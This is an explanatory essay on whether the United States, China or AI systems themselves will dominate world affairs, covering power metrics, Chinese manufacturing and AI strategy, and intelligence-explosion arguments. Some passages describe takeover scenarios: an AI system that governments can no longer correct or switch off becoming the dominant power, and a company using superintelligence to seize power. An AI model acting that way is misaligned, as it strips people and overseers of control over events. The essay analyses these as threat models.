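# Advanced AI, China's rise and which power will dominate the coming decades

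## What domination means and how it is measured

The United States has been the most powerful country since the end of the Cold War. China, after decades of fast growth, is now its only close rival, and many scholars have written about whether China will overtake it and what would follow. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have complicated the question, because AI might give one country a lead that the other could never make up, or leave neither in charge.

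Writers on the subject often speak of a power that will "dominate", but they mean different things by it. Some mean having the largest economy, while others mean being able to impose one's will on everybody else. A country could easily have the largest economy without that ability, so it helps to define the term before looking at the forecasts.

### Power as resources and power as outcomes

Many scholars start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. In *The Future of Power*, the international relations scholar Joseph Nye similarly defined power as the ability to affect others to produce the outcomes one wants, whether by coercion, payment or attraction.

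Both men define power by its results, which fits the ordinary sense of the word but makes power very hard to measure. ISS African Futures' *Global Power Shifts*, a forecasting study from a South African research institute, identifies the main problem, which is that Dahl's definition requires a counterfactual. Suppose a small country votes with China at the United Nations. An observer cannot tell from the vote alone whether Chinese pressure produced it or the country agreed with China all along.

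Analysts therefore tend to count resources instead, such as economic output, soldiers, weapons, technology and people. Anyone can observe these and rank countries by them, but the rankings predict results rather badly. *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (Tellis, Bially and colleagues, 2000), a study for the US Army, cites 1983 research by Frank Wayman, David Singer and Gary Goertz, who found that the side with the stronger military on the eve of war won less than half the time. That figure probably understates the value of military strength, because weak states that expect to lose often give way before any fighting starts, and those surrenders aren't counted. Still, some aggregate indicators ranked both Iraq and the Soviet Union as significant powers before Iraq proved ineffectual in war and the Soviet Union collapsed from within.

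A state must take several steps to turn its resources into the results it wants, and it can fail at any of them. It must first turn raw resources into usable capability. Tellis and colleagues focus largely on whether a government is efficient enough to convert a society's wealth and knowledge into forces that can fight. The state's leaders must then decide to use that capability, and they may judge that the dispute doesn't justify it. Finally, the capability has to work against people who are resisting it. Nye called turning resources into results "power conversion", according to a review of his book in E-International Relations.

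With AI, too, having a capability, deciding to use it and controlling events are separate steps. A government might have an AI system that could disable any rival's power grid, but never order its use. If it did, the rival might still have a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive a nuclear attack and could be used to retaliate. The government would not control a rival that could still destroy its cities. So a forecaster who shows that some state will have the best AI has established only the first step, and still has to argue that the state will use it and that doing so will give it control of events.

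### Superpowers, hegemons and machines

A superpower is a state able to project military, economic and political power across the world, and there can be more than one. A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and enforce the main rules among states, whether or not it does so by force. The usual example is the United States after 1945, which led the design of the United Nations and the postwar financial institutions. Domination is a much stronger condition than either, and no state in modern times has met it. It means that one actor has the lasting ability to settle the major questions of world affairs against the will of all others.

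The tariff dispute of 2025 shows that a superpower can use coercion without dominating its target. The United States imposed large tariffs on many countries, including China. Most Asian governments sought to negotiate. The *Asia Power Index 2025 Key Findings Report* (Patton and Sato, 2025) recounts that China instead responded with its own tariffs and tighter export controls on critical minerals.

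Three more terms come from the debate about AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence, which is still hypothetical, is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that many leaders of AI companies think superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if present trends hold, and that other researchers are more skeptical. A decisive strategic advantage, a phrase associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete domination if it chooses. A state could hold such an advantage for years without acting on it, and would then have the capability for domination without the control.

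Under these definitions, the dominant power does not have to be a state. Segal raises the possibility that a private AI company with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. An AI system could also become the dominant power. Suppose that several governments hand their factories, power grids and weapons over to one AI system because it runs them better than people do, and later discover that they cannot change its aims or switch it off. The system would dominate even though it had no territory, citizens or seat at the United Nations. Loss of control is the general name for a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct the AI systems that shape events.

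### The yardsticks and what they miss

The most common measure of a country's economic weight is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what its economy produces in a year. Comparing China's GDP with America's requires converting renminbi into dollars, either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP). Market exchange rates are the prices at which currencies trade. PPP adjusts for differences in local prices. A haircut costs less in China than in America, for example, so a renminbi spent there buys more than the exchange rate suggests.

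The choice between purchasing power parity (PPP) and market exchange rates can reverse the ranking. In 2014, newspapers used new PPP figures to announce that China was about to become the world's leading economic power. At market rates, the American economy was still 83% larger, and it remains larger by that measure today. The economist Jeffrey Frankel objected to the headlines in *How will we really know when China overtakes the US?*, published by the World Economic Forum. He argued that PPP is right for comparing living standards, but that market rates are right for comparing countries' weight in the world, because that depends on how much their money can buy on world markets.

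Frankel's argument is convincing for foreign investment or contributions to the International Monetary Fund. It is less convincing for his example of how many ships a navy can afford, because China builds its warships in its own yards and pays its sailors in renminbi. Market exchange rates also move for reasons that have little to do with strength. Frankel calculated in 2014 that China would need twelve years to catch up if it kept growing five percentage points faster than America and the exchange rate stayed constant. If the renminbi also gained 3% a year in real terms, China would need only about eight years, without producing anything extra.

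Another criticism of GDP, however it is converted, is that it ignores the cost of running a country. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley argues for measuring net resources, a country's assets minus its liabilities, and finds weaknesses in China that gross figures don't show. A rough stand-in for net resources is GDP multiplied by GDP per person, or Y²/N, where Y is GDP and N is population. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so with an equal GDP it would score a quarter as much, and it would need about twice America's GDP to match its score.

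That severe discount makes sense for a country where most people are poor and consume nearly all they produce, but less sense where a large population supplies many scientists. China has more than three times as many research and development personnel as the United States, according to Lowy Institute figures reported in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Shen, 2026, *China narrows US lead in Asia power index*). The Lowy Institute is an Australian think tank. In the formula, those personnel add to the divisor like anyone else and count in China's favor only through the output they have already produced.

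Military spending looks like a more direct measure, but the comparison depends on how spending is counted. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, put American spending in 2025 at $954 billion and Chinese spending at an estimated $336 billion, a ratio of 2.8 to 1, down from 3.2 to 1 a year earlier. SIPRI converts at market exchange rates, which understates China's military effort because Chinese wages and prices are lower. It also counts military aid as spending by the donor. American spending fell 7.5%, mainly because of a sharp cut in such aid, chiefly for Ukraine, so it fell much more than American forces shrank.

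A year's budget also leaves out the weapons a country has accumulated over decades, how well it trains its troops, and where it keeps them. Patton and Sato rate the United States ahead of China in overall military capability but behind it in posture within Asia, because American commitments span the globe while Chinese forces are concentrated near home. In a war over Taiwan, posture in Asia might matter more than overall capability.

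Composite indices try to get around these problems by combining many measures. The best known for this rivalry is the Lowy Institute's Asia Power Index, which ranks 27 countries and territories. The 2025 edition has 131 indicators under eight headings, four for resources (what countries have) and four for influence (what they do with it). The overall score is a weighted average, and any country at 70 or above counts as a superpower. In the 2026 edition, the United States scored 78.9 and China 73.6. India came third with 40.5 (The Straits Times, *China closes military gap with US, upsetting Asia’s power balance*, 2026). The 5.3-point gap between the United States and China was the smallest since the index began in 2018.

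The institute's researchers attribute the change more to American mistakes than to Chinese advances. *United States stumbles* (Marston and Sato, 2026) reports that US diplomatic influence suffered its largest decline on record after the Trump administration's war with Iran and other unpopular decisions. The index captures this decline, which a count of resources would miss, because a country can lose influence while its economy and arsenal stay much the same size. The researchers also calculate a "power gap", the difference between a country's actual score and the score expected from its resources. India's is large and negative. However, the index covers influence in Asia only, and the threshold of 70 is a convention. Two countries can both pass it, as the United States and China do now, without either being able to overrule the other.

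ISS African Futures uses three more indices, all from the Pardee Institute at the University of Denver. The simplest gives equal weight to a country's shares of the world's embassies, military spending, nuclear weapons, trade and net resources. The Global Power Index has more components and weights them partly by expert judgment. The third covers pairs of countries and combines how much they deal with each other and how far one depends on the other. In projections to 2050, China's power converges with America's and often passes it, depending on the index and scenario. Any single year given for China's overtaking therefore depends partly on the choice of weights.

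The institute says its most important limitation is that it cannot model the actions and intentions of leaders, the middle link of the chain. The technology measure in its forecasting model is based on investment in information and communication equipment, so it might barely capture a country's lead in AI, even if its best system were far ahead of everyone else's. The Global Power Index also gives much of its weight to things that build up slowly, on the view that national power rarely rises or falls abruptly. That is a reasonable reading of the past two centuries, but people who expect superintelligence to transform world politics reject this assumption, so the index cannot be used as evidence against them.

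### Where the two expectations came from

The expectation that China will lead grew out of its economic record. By 2014 its economy had grown at about 10% a year for three decades, which Frankel called a historical miracle, and simple extrapolation would soon put it in first place. The Lowy Institute published its first Asia Power Index in 2018, and the South China Morning Post's *The Trump effect* reported it with a headline that China would eclipse American power in Asia by 2030. The United States scored 85 on that first index. It has since lost about six points, though the institute has changed the countries and indicators it includes, and with four years left until 2030 the United States is still ahead.

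The expectation that AI will decide which power dominates became prominent in 2017. On July 20 of that year, China's State Council released a national plan for AI, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said that China should build a first-mover advantage. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The council also acknowledged Chinese weaknesses, including in core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan's stated aims were economic growth, better public services, social stability and national security, and did not include dominance over other countries.

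Russian president Vladimir Putin gave that idea its best-known expression six weeks later, when he told students on September 1 that whoever became the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world", according to the translation in Associated Press' *Putin* (2017). People constantly quote that line but usually omit that he also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. In *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, a report for Fortune, Meyer (2017) connected the warning to Bostrom's and Elon Musk's fear that superintelligence might develop so quickly that whoever built it first, or the AI itself, would end up with an inordinate amount of power.

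Putin offered no argument for his claim, and others have since supplied quite different ones. Brookings' *Whoever leads in artificial intelligence in 2030 will rule the world until 2100* (2020) borrowed his phrase to make an economic argument. It treated AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, and argued that the winner would be the country that most successfully invests in it, adapts its businesses to it and shares out the gains. The author expected that to be the United States. "Rule" in this sense means being the richest and most productive country for a long time. This has little in common with a decisive strategic advantage, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

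### Four views

Some forecasters expect China to become the leading power because of its size and industry. They see AI as one more technology that a great manufacturing country will adopt. Scholars use the term "power transition" for a rising state overtaking a leading one, together with the danger of war that may come with it.

Others think the first state to build superintelligence will dominate, whatever the size of its economy. Many expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI, which would turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

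Others accept that AI will become that powerful but doubt that any government will stay in control of it. They expect power to pass to the AI systems themselves, so it would hardly matter which country had built them.

The remaining view is that power will stay divided. Its supporters point to nuclear deterrence, how quickly rivals copy new technology, and the many countries that would rather play the two superpowers off against each other than submit to either.

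The disagreement over China is partly about whether its GDP will pass America's, by which measure, and how much political power would follow. The disagreement over AI is largely about how long a lead can last. That depends on compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI, and on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first makers into ordinary use or to other countries. A company may keep a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, to itself. But its lead is worth much less if an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, matches it soon afterwards. Even if a lead lasted, it would still be uncertain whether people could keep control of the AI systems behind it and how a government would use the advantage.

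## The view that China's size and industry will decide

The argument that China will lead is older than its economic boom. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski made it in 1958, in his textbook *World Politics*. He expected the United States to remain the leading power for the rest of the twentieth century and perhaps longer, but thought "the position will eventually pass to China". China was then one of the poorest countries in the world, and Organski based his prediction mainly on its population.

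### Population times productivity

Organski's ideas grew into power transition theory, which starts from the fact that a country's output is its population multiplied by its output per person. A government can do little about population in the short run, but productivity can rise quickly in a poor country that adopts methods the rich ones already use. A populous country that industrializes will therefore narrow the productivity gap, and its larger population will eventually push its total output above the leader's.

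China's economy can grow as large as America's while its people are still much poorer. Lau (2026), in *China in the Global Economy*, puts output per person in 2025 at $14,197 in China and $89,962 in America, more than six times as much. Because China has about four times as many people, its economy was 65% as large as America's at market exchange rates. It would match America's once the average Chinese person produced about a quarter as much as the average American. South Korea and Taiwan are already well above that level, and people who hold this view see no reason why China should stay below it forever.

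Beckley's measure of net resources, by contrast, counts a large population against a country. *The Topography of Geopolitics*, published in The Strategy Bridge, notes that Beckley found the United States far ahead on this measure. The two schools can accept the same statistics and still disagree about which country is stronger.

Kugler and Tamen give a fuller version of the theory in *Regional Challenge*, an essay from the years after the September 11 attacks. They add a third component of power, political capacity, which is roughly a government's ability to draw resources from its society and use them. But they regard population as the condition for being a great power at all. In their account, Britain, France and Germany could compete for first place only because most of the world had not yet industrialized. They call a state "dominant" if it is the recognized leader and manages a coalition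 that supports its rules, which is a much weaker condition than domination.

They expected China to overtake the United States in thirty to fifty years, assuming it stayed in one piece, avoided a world war and kept a capable government. They admitted that nobody can predict political capacity, and left it out of their projections because they thought it could affect when China would overtake the United States but not whether it would.

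The direction of that forecast has held up better than its details. Kugler and Tamen used an estimate that China would grow 5.5% a year until 2015, but by Lau's figures its growth averaged more than 10% in both the 1990s and the 2000s. They also expected the European Union to gain on the United States and become the largest economy, whereas the euro area has mostly grown more slowly. Even researchers who accept the theory are uncertain about the timing. *The politics of population* (Kugler and Swaminathan, 2006) projected that China would replace the United States as the dominant power by the end of this century, and only if China's political capacity was high.

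The older cases are mixed too. Kugler and Tamen compare China's rise to Germany overtaking Britain, and to the United States and the Soviet Union later overtaking both. The American case fits the theory well, but the Soviet Union never came close to American productivity, despite having more people. Kugler and Tamen would presumably blame its economic system, since they observe that countries with closed, government-guided economies have mostly failed to develop. China prospered after it moved away from that system, but its government has recently been tightening its control over banks and investment. The theory also doesn't imply that China would stay first. India now has more people, and Kugler and Tamen expect it to rise after China, in the second half of the century.

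The theory is best known for its warning about war, which Kugler and Tammen think is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the leader or has just passed it. The Harvard scholar Graham Allison made a similar idea famous as "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve ended in war.

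Those cases concern the risk of war, so they provide little evidence about whether the larger state ends up in charge. Germany lost both of its wars against Britain and its allies, and Japan lost to the United States. Kim and Gates (2015) point out in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* that Organski was confident about China's rise but cautious about predicting a great-power war over it.

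### Factories, power stations and shipyards

People who hold this view today tend to point more to what China already produces than to its population. China accounts for about 28% of world manufacturing by value added and the United States for about 17%, according to World Bank data reported in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026). China's share was only about 6% at the start of the century, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a Washington think tank that campaigns for a more active American industrial policy. ITIF also cites a forecast by the United Nations' industrial agency that the American share will fall to 11% by 2030.

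China makes advanced goods as well as simple ones. ITIF's *The Hamilton Index, 2026* (2026) covers ten advanced industries, from machinery to pharmaceuticals, and finds that China produced 24.9% of their combined output in 2022 and the United States 22.3%. The American total depends heavily on software and internet services. Excluding those, China's share was nearly 29%, while America's has been between 17% and 19% since 2011. China made 42% of the world's basic metals, 38.5% of its electrical equipment and a third of its machinery. The United States led in pharmaceuticals and in a category that includes aircraft.

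Figures in dollars probably understate how fast China is gaining market share, because Chinese producers have been cutting their prices. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a Rhodium Group study for the US Chamber of Commerce, estimates that for many products China's gains in market share are about twice as large by volume as by value. It also counts 315 products for which China supplied more than half of world exports in 2024, up from 192 in 2021.

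The gap in electricity is wider. China consumed 10,573 terawatt-hours in 2025 and the United States 4,536, according to figures from the research group Ember that Switchgear Magazine reported. Chinese consumption rose by 503 terawatt-hours that year, which was 59% of global growth. All the world's data centers together used 788 terawatt-hours, according to Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new energy in 2025*, so China's increase was nearly two-thirds of their total consumption. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) shows that China also burned slightly less fossil fuel for electricity, so the growth didn't make its power supply more dependent on imported fuel.

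Chinese shipyards deliver more than half of the world's commercial tonnage, while American yards deliver well under 1%. Chinese factories also installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54% of the world total, according to a compilation by the Chinese hardware supplier Yijin Solution. American factories installed roughly 34,000.

Chinese universities produce well over a million engineering graduates a year, several times the American number, although these figures are harder to compare because the two countries define the degree differently. Their research has also improved. Lau reports that Chinese authors overtook Americans in 2020 in the number of papers among the most cited 1%. But he also reports that China spends only 7% of its research budget on basic research, about half the American proportion, and that its accumulated research investment is still far behind America's.

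These comparisons include only China and the United States. According to World Bank figures, the United States, the eurozone and Japan together account for about 37% of world manufacturing, compared with China's 28%. Whether China has industrial superiority therefore depends on whether America's allies would pool their production with the United States in a crisis.

### Why production might matter more than services

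GDP is an imperfect measure of military strength because it counts haircuts and lawsuits as well as missiles. In a long war, both sides would use up their initial stocks of weapons, and the advantage would pass to whichever could replace its losses faster. The United States had that advantage in the Second World War, when its shipyards and aircraft factories far outproduced Japan's. People who expect industry to decide the present rivalry point out that China now has the advantage in shipbuilding.

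They argue that in peacetime, a country that stops making things eventually forgets how. ITIF contends that innovation isn't enough without domestic or allied production, because much of the profit and practical knowledge ends up wherever the factories are. In its research series on "power industries", it warns that the United States could decline to second-tier status while China rises to global hegemony.

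ITIF probably overstates the rivalry when it calls the competition zero-sum. The ten industries made up 11.6% of the world economy in both 1995 and 2022, so one country's larger share did mean a smaller share for others. But the world economy grew a great deal over that period, and American output in these industries rose by about 200% on average. A country's standard of living depends more on how much it produces than on its share, though shares matter more in war or when one country tries to cut another off.

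The rare-earth controls of 2025 are an example of the second. Rare earths are metals used in powerful magnets, and therefore in electric motors, missiles and fighter jets. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Within weeks, some foreign carmakers had run out of magnets and were halting production lines. In October, China announced wider controls that also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States in turn reduced a tariff and suspended a rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to many more Chinese companies.

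America spends well under a billion dollars a year on imported rare-earth metals and compounds, a tiny fraction of its GDP. Yet China could threaten car and weapons production on several continents, because no other country could supply enough refined material at short notice. Comparing the two countries' total output would not show this leverage.

But China obtained only relief from measures directed at it, which is far from being able to dictate to the United States on other matters. Such leverage also tends to weaken with use, because using it gives other countries a reason to build their own refineries. Boullenois and colleagues describe how China is trying to prevent this with controls on processing technology and legal rules that make it costlier for foreign firms to change suppliers.

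China's surplus in manufactured goods has roughly doubled since 2019, to around $2 trillion. Admirers of its industrial strength less often mention that this is partly because Chinese households buy too little of what the factories make. Boullenois and colleagues find falling profits, weak private investment and a growing share of loss-making firms in industries such as chemicals. Spare capacity would be useful in a war, but in peacetime it leaves China dependent on foreign customers, whose governments can put up tariffs.

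### AI as one more industrial technology

People who hold this view can still think AI is extremely important. They expect its benefits to come as electricity's did, through millions of improvements in factories, ports, mines and hospitals, and they expect the country with the most places to use it to gain the most. The exact date a laboratory reaches some level of capability would then matter less than how widely and cheaply people use AI.

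According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage. China also has competitive models, but it is betting more on wide adoption, low prices and building AI into physical systems.

The Chinese government's main program for spreading the use of AI is "AI Plus", which it launched in August 2025 and followed with separate plans for energy and manufacturing. Boullenois and colleagues report that the manufacturing plan, from January 2026, calls for three to five general-purpose models in industry, 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstrated uses, including robotics, quality control and predicting when machines will break down. The state also creates demand directly by telling its own companies to buy AI products and by favoring domestic suppliers. China used the same approach for electric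 cars, combining subsidies for manufacturers with incentives for buyers and a network of chargers.

The strategy might well work for robots, since China makes them and has the factories to test them in. It also suits AI built into other products. More than twenty Chinese carmakers have announced plans to put large AI models into their vehicles, and the main phone brands have already added them to their operating systems. A foreign government that blocked Chinese AI software might still let in the cars and phones that contain it.

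So far, however, there is little evidence that AI is benefiting factory production. Boullenois and colleagues cite a Chinese government-affiliated institute which found that even in manufacturing companies, 74% of large language model use was in marketing, services and operations. Use in production was low but growing quickly. Worldwide, AI has earned money fastest in services, which make up only a little over half of China's economy, compared with about three-quarters in advanced economies. Chinese customers are also reluctant to pay for software. In one ranking of the hundred largest AI applications by recurring revenue, Chinese companies earned 1.23% of the total.

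The premise that adoption matters most doesn't settle which country will win, either. The 2020 Brookings essay started from much the same premise and favored the United States. The argument that adoption will put China ahead also depends on factories gaining more from AI than offices do, which is still a forecast.

### Spreading Chinese AI abroad

The most developed Chinese argument for this strategy is in *China's AI Strategy*, an essay Di Dongsheng published in September 2025. Di is a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing who often exchanges views with government officials. He compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to a Daoist's quest for immortality, in which the seeker hopes for sudden enlightenment. He likens Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps getting better at particular jobs.

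Di thinks the decisive resources will be data and cash flow, and that both are found mainly outside China and the United States, where more than six billion people live. He argues that whichever country's AI serves most of these people will collect more data, earn more money and improve faster. He therefore wants China to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI, "even at a loss if necessary". The products he has in mind include self-driving vehicles, household robots, medical diagnosis and even military systems.

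Open-weight models are central to the plan. Di likens releasing them to Mao Zedong's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists built up strength in rural areas before attacking the cities. American companies mostly charge for access to their best models. If Chinese companies give away models that are nearly as good, developers elsewhere will build on them, and the Americans will find it harder to charge monopoly prices. Di wants China to repeat in AI the "price revolution" that its factories brought about in industrial goods.

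Boullenois and colleagues report that Chinese AI developers have already undercut foreign rivals by as much as 90–97%, and that one of them, Zhipu, has sold coding tools for about $3 a month, around a seventh of the price of comparable American products. Another, MiniMax, earned 19% of its revenue abroad in 2023 and more than 70% by 2025.

Di doesn't address a difficulty in his plan. When a hospital in Brazil downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the Chinese developer receives neither the hospital's data nor its money. To get those, the developer needs customers to use a service it hosts or to buy a connected product, such as a car. Free models can attract customers to paid services, but they also make it easier for competitors to offer the same services. Boullenois and colleagues doubt that Chinese firms can keep prices this low, and note that Alibaba has begun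 looking for ways to earn more from its models.

Di also wrote when it was easier to dismiss American hopes for a breakthrough, which he saw as mostly a comfort to a tech industry under pressure. He expected AI to approach superintelligence but never reach it. Eight months later, JPMorganChase discussed Anthropic's Mythos, a model that had found software vulnerabilities missed by the best human experts, and warned that such systems could widen the gap between countries overnight. This doesn't refute Di's case for cheap and widespread AI, but it makes it riskier to assume that the most advanced models will be only slightly more useful than the cheap ones.

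### When the technology itself changes

Critics of this view have a strong counterexample in China's own history. In 1820 China produced more than 30% of the world's output and the United States less than 3%, according to the historical estimates that Lau uses. China also had more than a third of the world's people. By 1950 its share of output had fallen below 5%. Britain had been a very peripheral part of Europe, according to an interview in Tufts Now (2026), yet it acquired a worldwide empire. In the First Opium War, which began in 1839, a British expedition with a few steamships defeated China, then the world's largest economy.

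An analyst who compared total output in 1820 would have expected China, not Britain, to become the dominant power. But Britain had a new way of producing things, and China's size was of little help until China adopted it too. If AI changes production as much, today's shares of steel, ships and machinery could be as poor a guide to future power as the size of China's harvest was in 1820.

People who expect industry to decide which power dominates can reply that this example supports their view. Britain won because it had industrialized first, while most of China's output was food that farmers grew and ate themselves. Today China has the modern factories. Lau adds that once someone has shown that a technology works, others find their own way to it, so catching up is "only a matter of time". He gives the atomic bomb and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as examples.

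The difficulty with Lau's reply is that the time it takes to catch up can vary widely. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but China took well over a century to recover from missing the Industrial Revolution, and foreign powers did it a great deal of harm in the meantime. Industrial strength will probably matter as much as proponents of this view think if Chinese companies can match each new American system within months, but it might not if the leader can pull away for several years.

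AI could also undermine the view's original calculation, population times productivity, which assumes that people do the work. Di himself expects AI to destroy jobs without creating many new ones. If he is right, a country could add to its workforce by building data centers and robots, and China's extra billion people would be less of an advantage and might even become an expense. China would still have more electricity and more robot factories than any other country. But it would need very large numbers of advanced chips, which Boullenois and colleagues list among the products where Chinese firms have not yet caught up.

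## The view that the first state with superintelligence will dominate

People who expect superintelligence to decide which power dominates can accept most of the case for China's industry. But they think that if a state had machines that did research far faster than people, it would soon be able to build things its rivals couldn't. A lead in steel and ships would then do little to help China, just as its harvests did little to help it in the Opium War.

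The British mathematician I. J. Good described the basic mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that was better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

### From automated research to an unbeatable lead

The argument begins with an AI system that can do the work of an AI researcher, which means thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Its owner can run many copies day and night, so research speeds up. The copies produce a better system, which does the next round of research, and progress speeds up again. A rival that stays six months behind then faces a widening gap in capability, because the leader makes more progress in each six months. By the time the rival has automated its own research, the leader may have used its systems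 to invent new technologies, run much of its economy and design weapons that nobody else can counter.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters believe that once AI does most AI research, the gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow, so even a small initial lead could become insurmountable. They also assume that people will keep control of the AI they build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the possible result as a change from anarchy to hierarchy among states, unless the AI escapes control and becomes the dominant power itself.

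Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the speed at which a system improves depends on two things, the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") and the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"):

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Automating AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because the remaining problems might get harder too quickly. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that research effort rises in proportion to capability. If the difficulty of further progress stays constant, capability doubles at regular intervals. The intervals shorten only if the difficulty falls or if effort rises more than in proportion to capability. If the difficulty rises as fast as capability, capability grows by the same amount each year.

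Bostrom then considered whether the takeoff would be shorter than the leading project's lead over its competitors. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably be over before a second project began its own, and the first project could then gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. He called one possible outcome a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

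### Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Amodei

Bostrom did not name the projects or give a date. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned Bostrom's argument into a forecast about the United States and China in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and that automated researchers might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he argued that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time.

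Aschenbrenner expected the military advantage to hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors and targeting would improve missile defense, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile on the other side. But he recommended a deal rather than an attack. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence. This plan for peace depended on the United States winning the race, but he thought China could put up a serious fight and that the United States might lose.

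In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, agree that a country that alone had superintelligence would have a huge advantage. They compare it to the Spanish conquerors who defeated the Aztecs. But they expect rivals to sabotage any country's attempt to gain that advantage before it succeeds.

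The Aztec comparison isn't straightforward, because Hernán Cortés's technology helped him a great deal but probably wouldn't have been enough without indigenous allies and disease. He had steel, guns and horses, but he landed with only a few hundred men. He took the Aztec capital with the help of tens of thousands of allies, after smallpox had killed many of its defenders.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of the argument but wants to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He said this process, known as recursive self-improvement, was "starting to happen" across the industry. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development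 among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei would have American companies slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei warned that if those projects got ahead and kept control of their AI, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. His company competes with the Chinese developers he wants to hold back, though he had made similar arguments before. In an early 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he compared powerful AI to a new country of ten million people, each as able as a Nobel Prize winner in every field. He expected this to speed up a country's economy and science, and probably to help it analyze intelligence and control swarms of drones.

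In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei said that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If China's developers kept to the same limits, there might be no intelligence explosion for anyone to win, but if they didn't, the United States could lose the lead he wants it to keep.

President Trump opposed slowing down AI on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

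### What a six-month lead is worth

How much a lead in months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind, so six months is a reasonable figure to use. If capability doubles every *d* months, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI 2^(6/*d*) times as capable.

The evaluation organization METR measures AI capability by the length of the tasks that AI can do, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with its earlier estimate of seven months. For faster rates, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, uses estimates by the researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They thought that automating AI research might make software progress three to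 six times as fast, which would cut its doubling time from six months to one or two.

| Doubling time | Size of a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times |
| 2 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The lead in time is the same in every row, so the table shows why people who expect an intelligence explosion care so much about a few months. But the top two rows measure task length and the bottom two measure how efficiently software uses computing power, and neither measures power over other countries.

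At METR's rate, a leader whose AI could handle a 32-hour programming job would face a follower whose AI could handle a 10-hour one. Task length doesn't translate into power at a fixed rate, so the follower's army wouldn't be 3.2 times weaker. METR counts a task length as within reach if the AI succeeds half the time, and the follower could often get the same work done by splitting the job up, making several attempts or having people check the result. On the other hand, a small difference in ability could matter enormously if it let a state break into a rival's military network when it would otherwise have failed.

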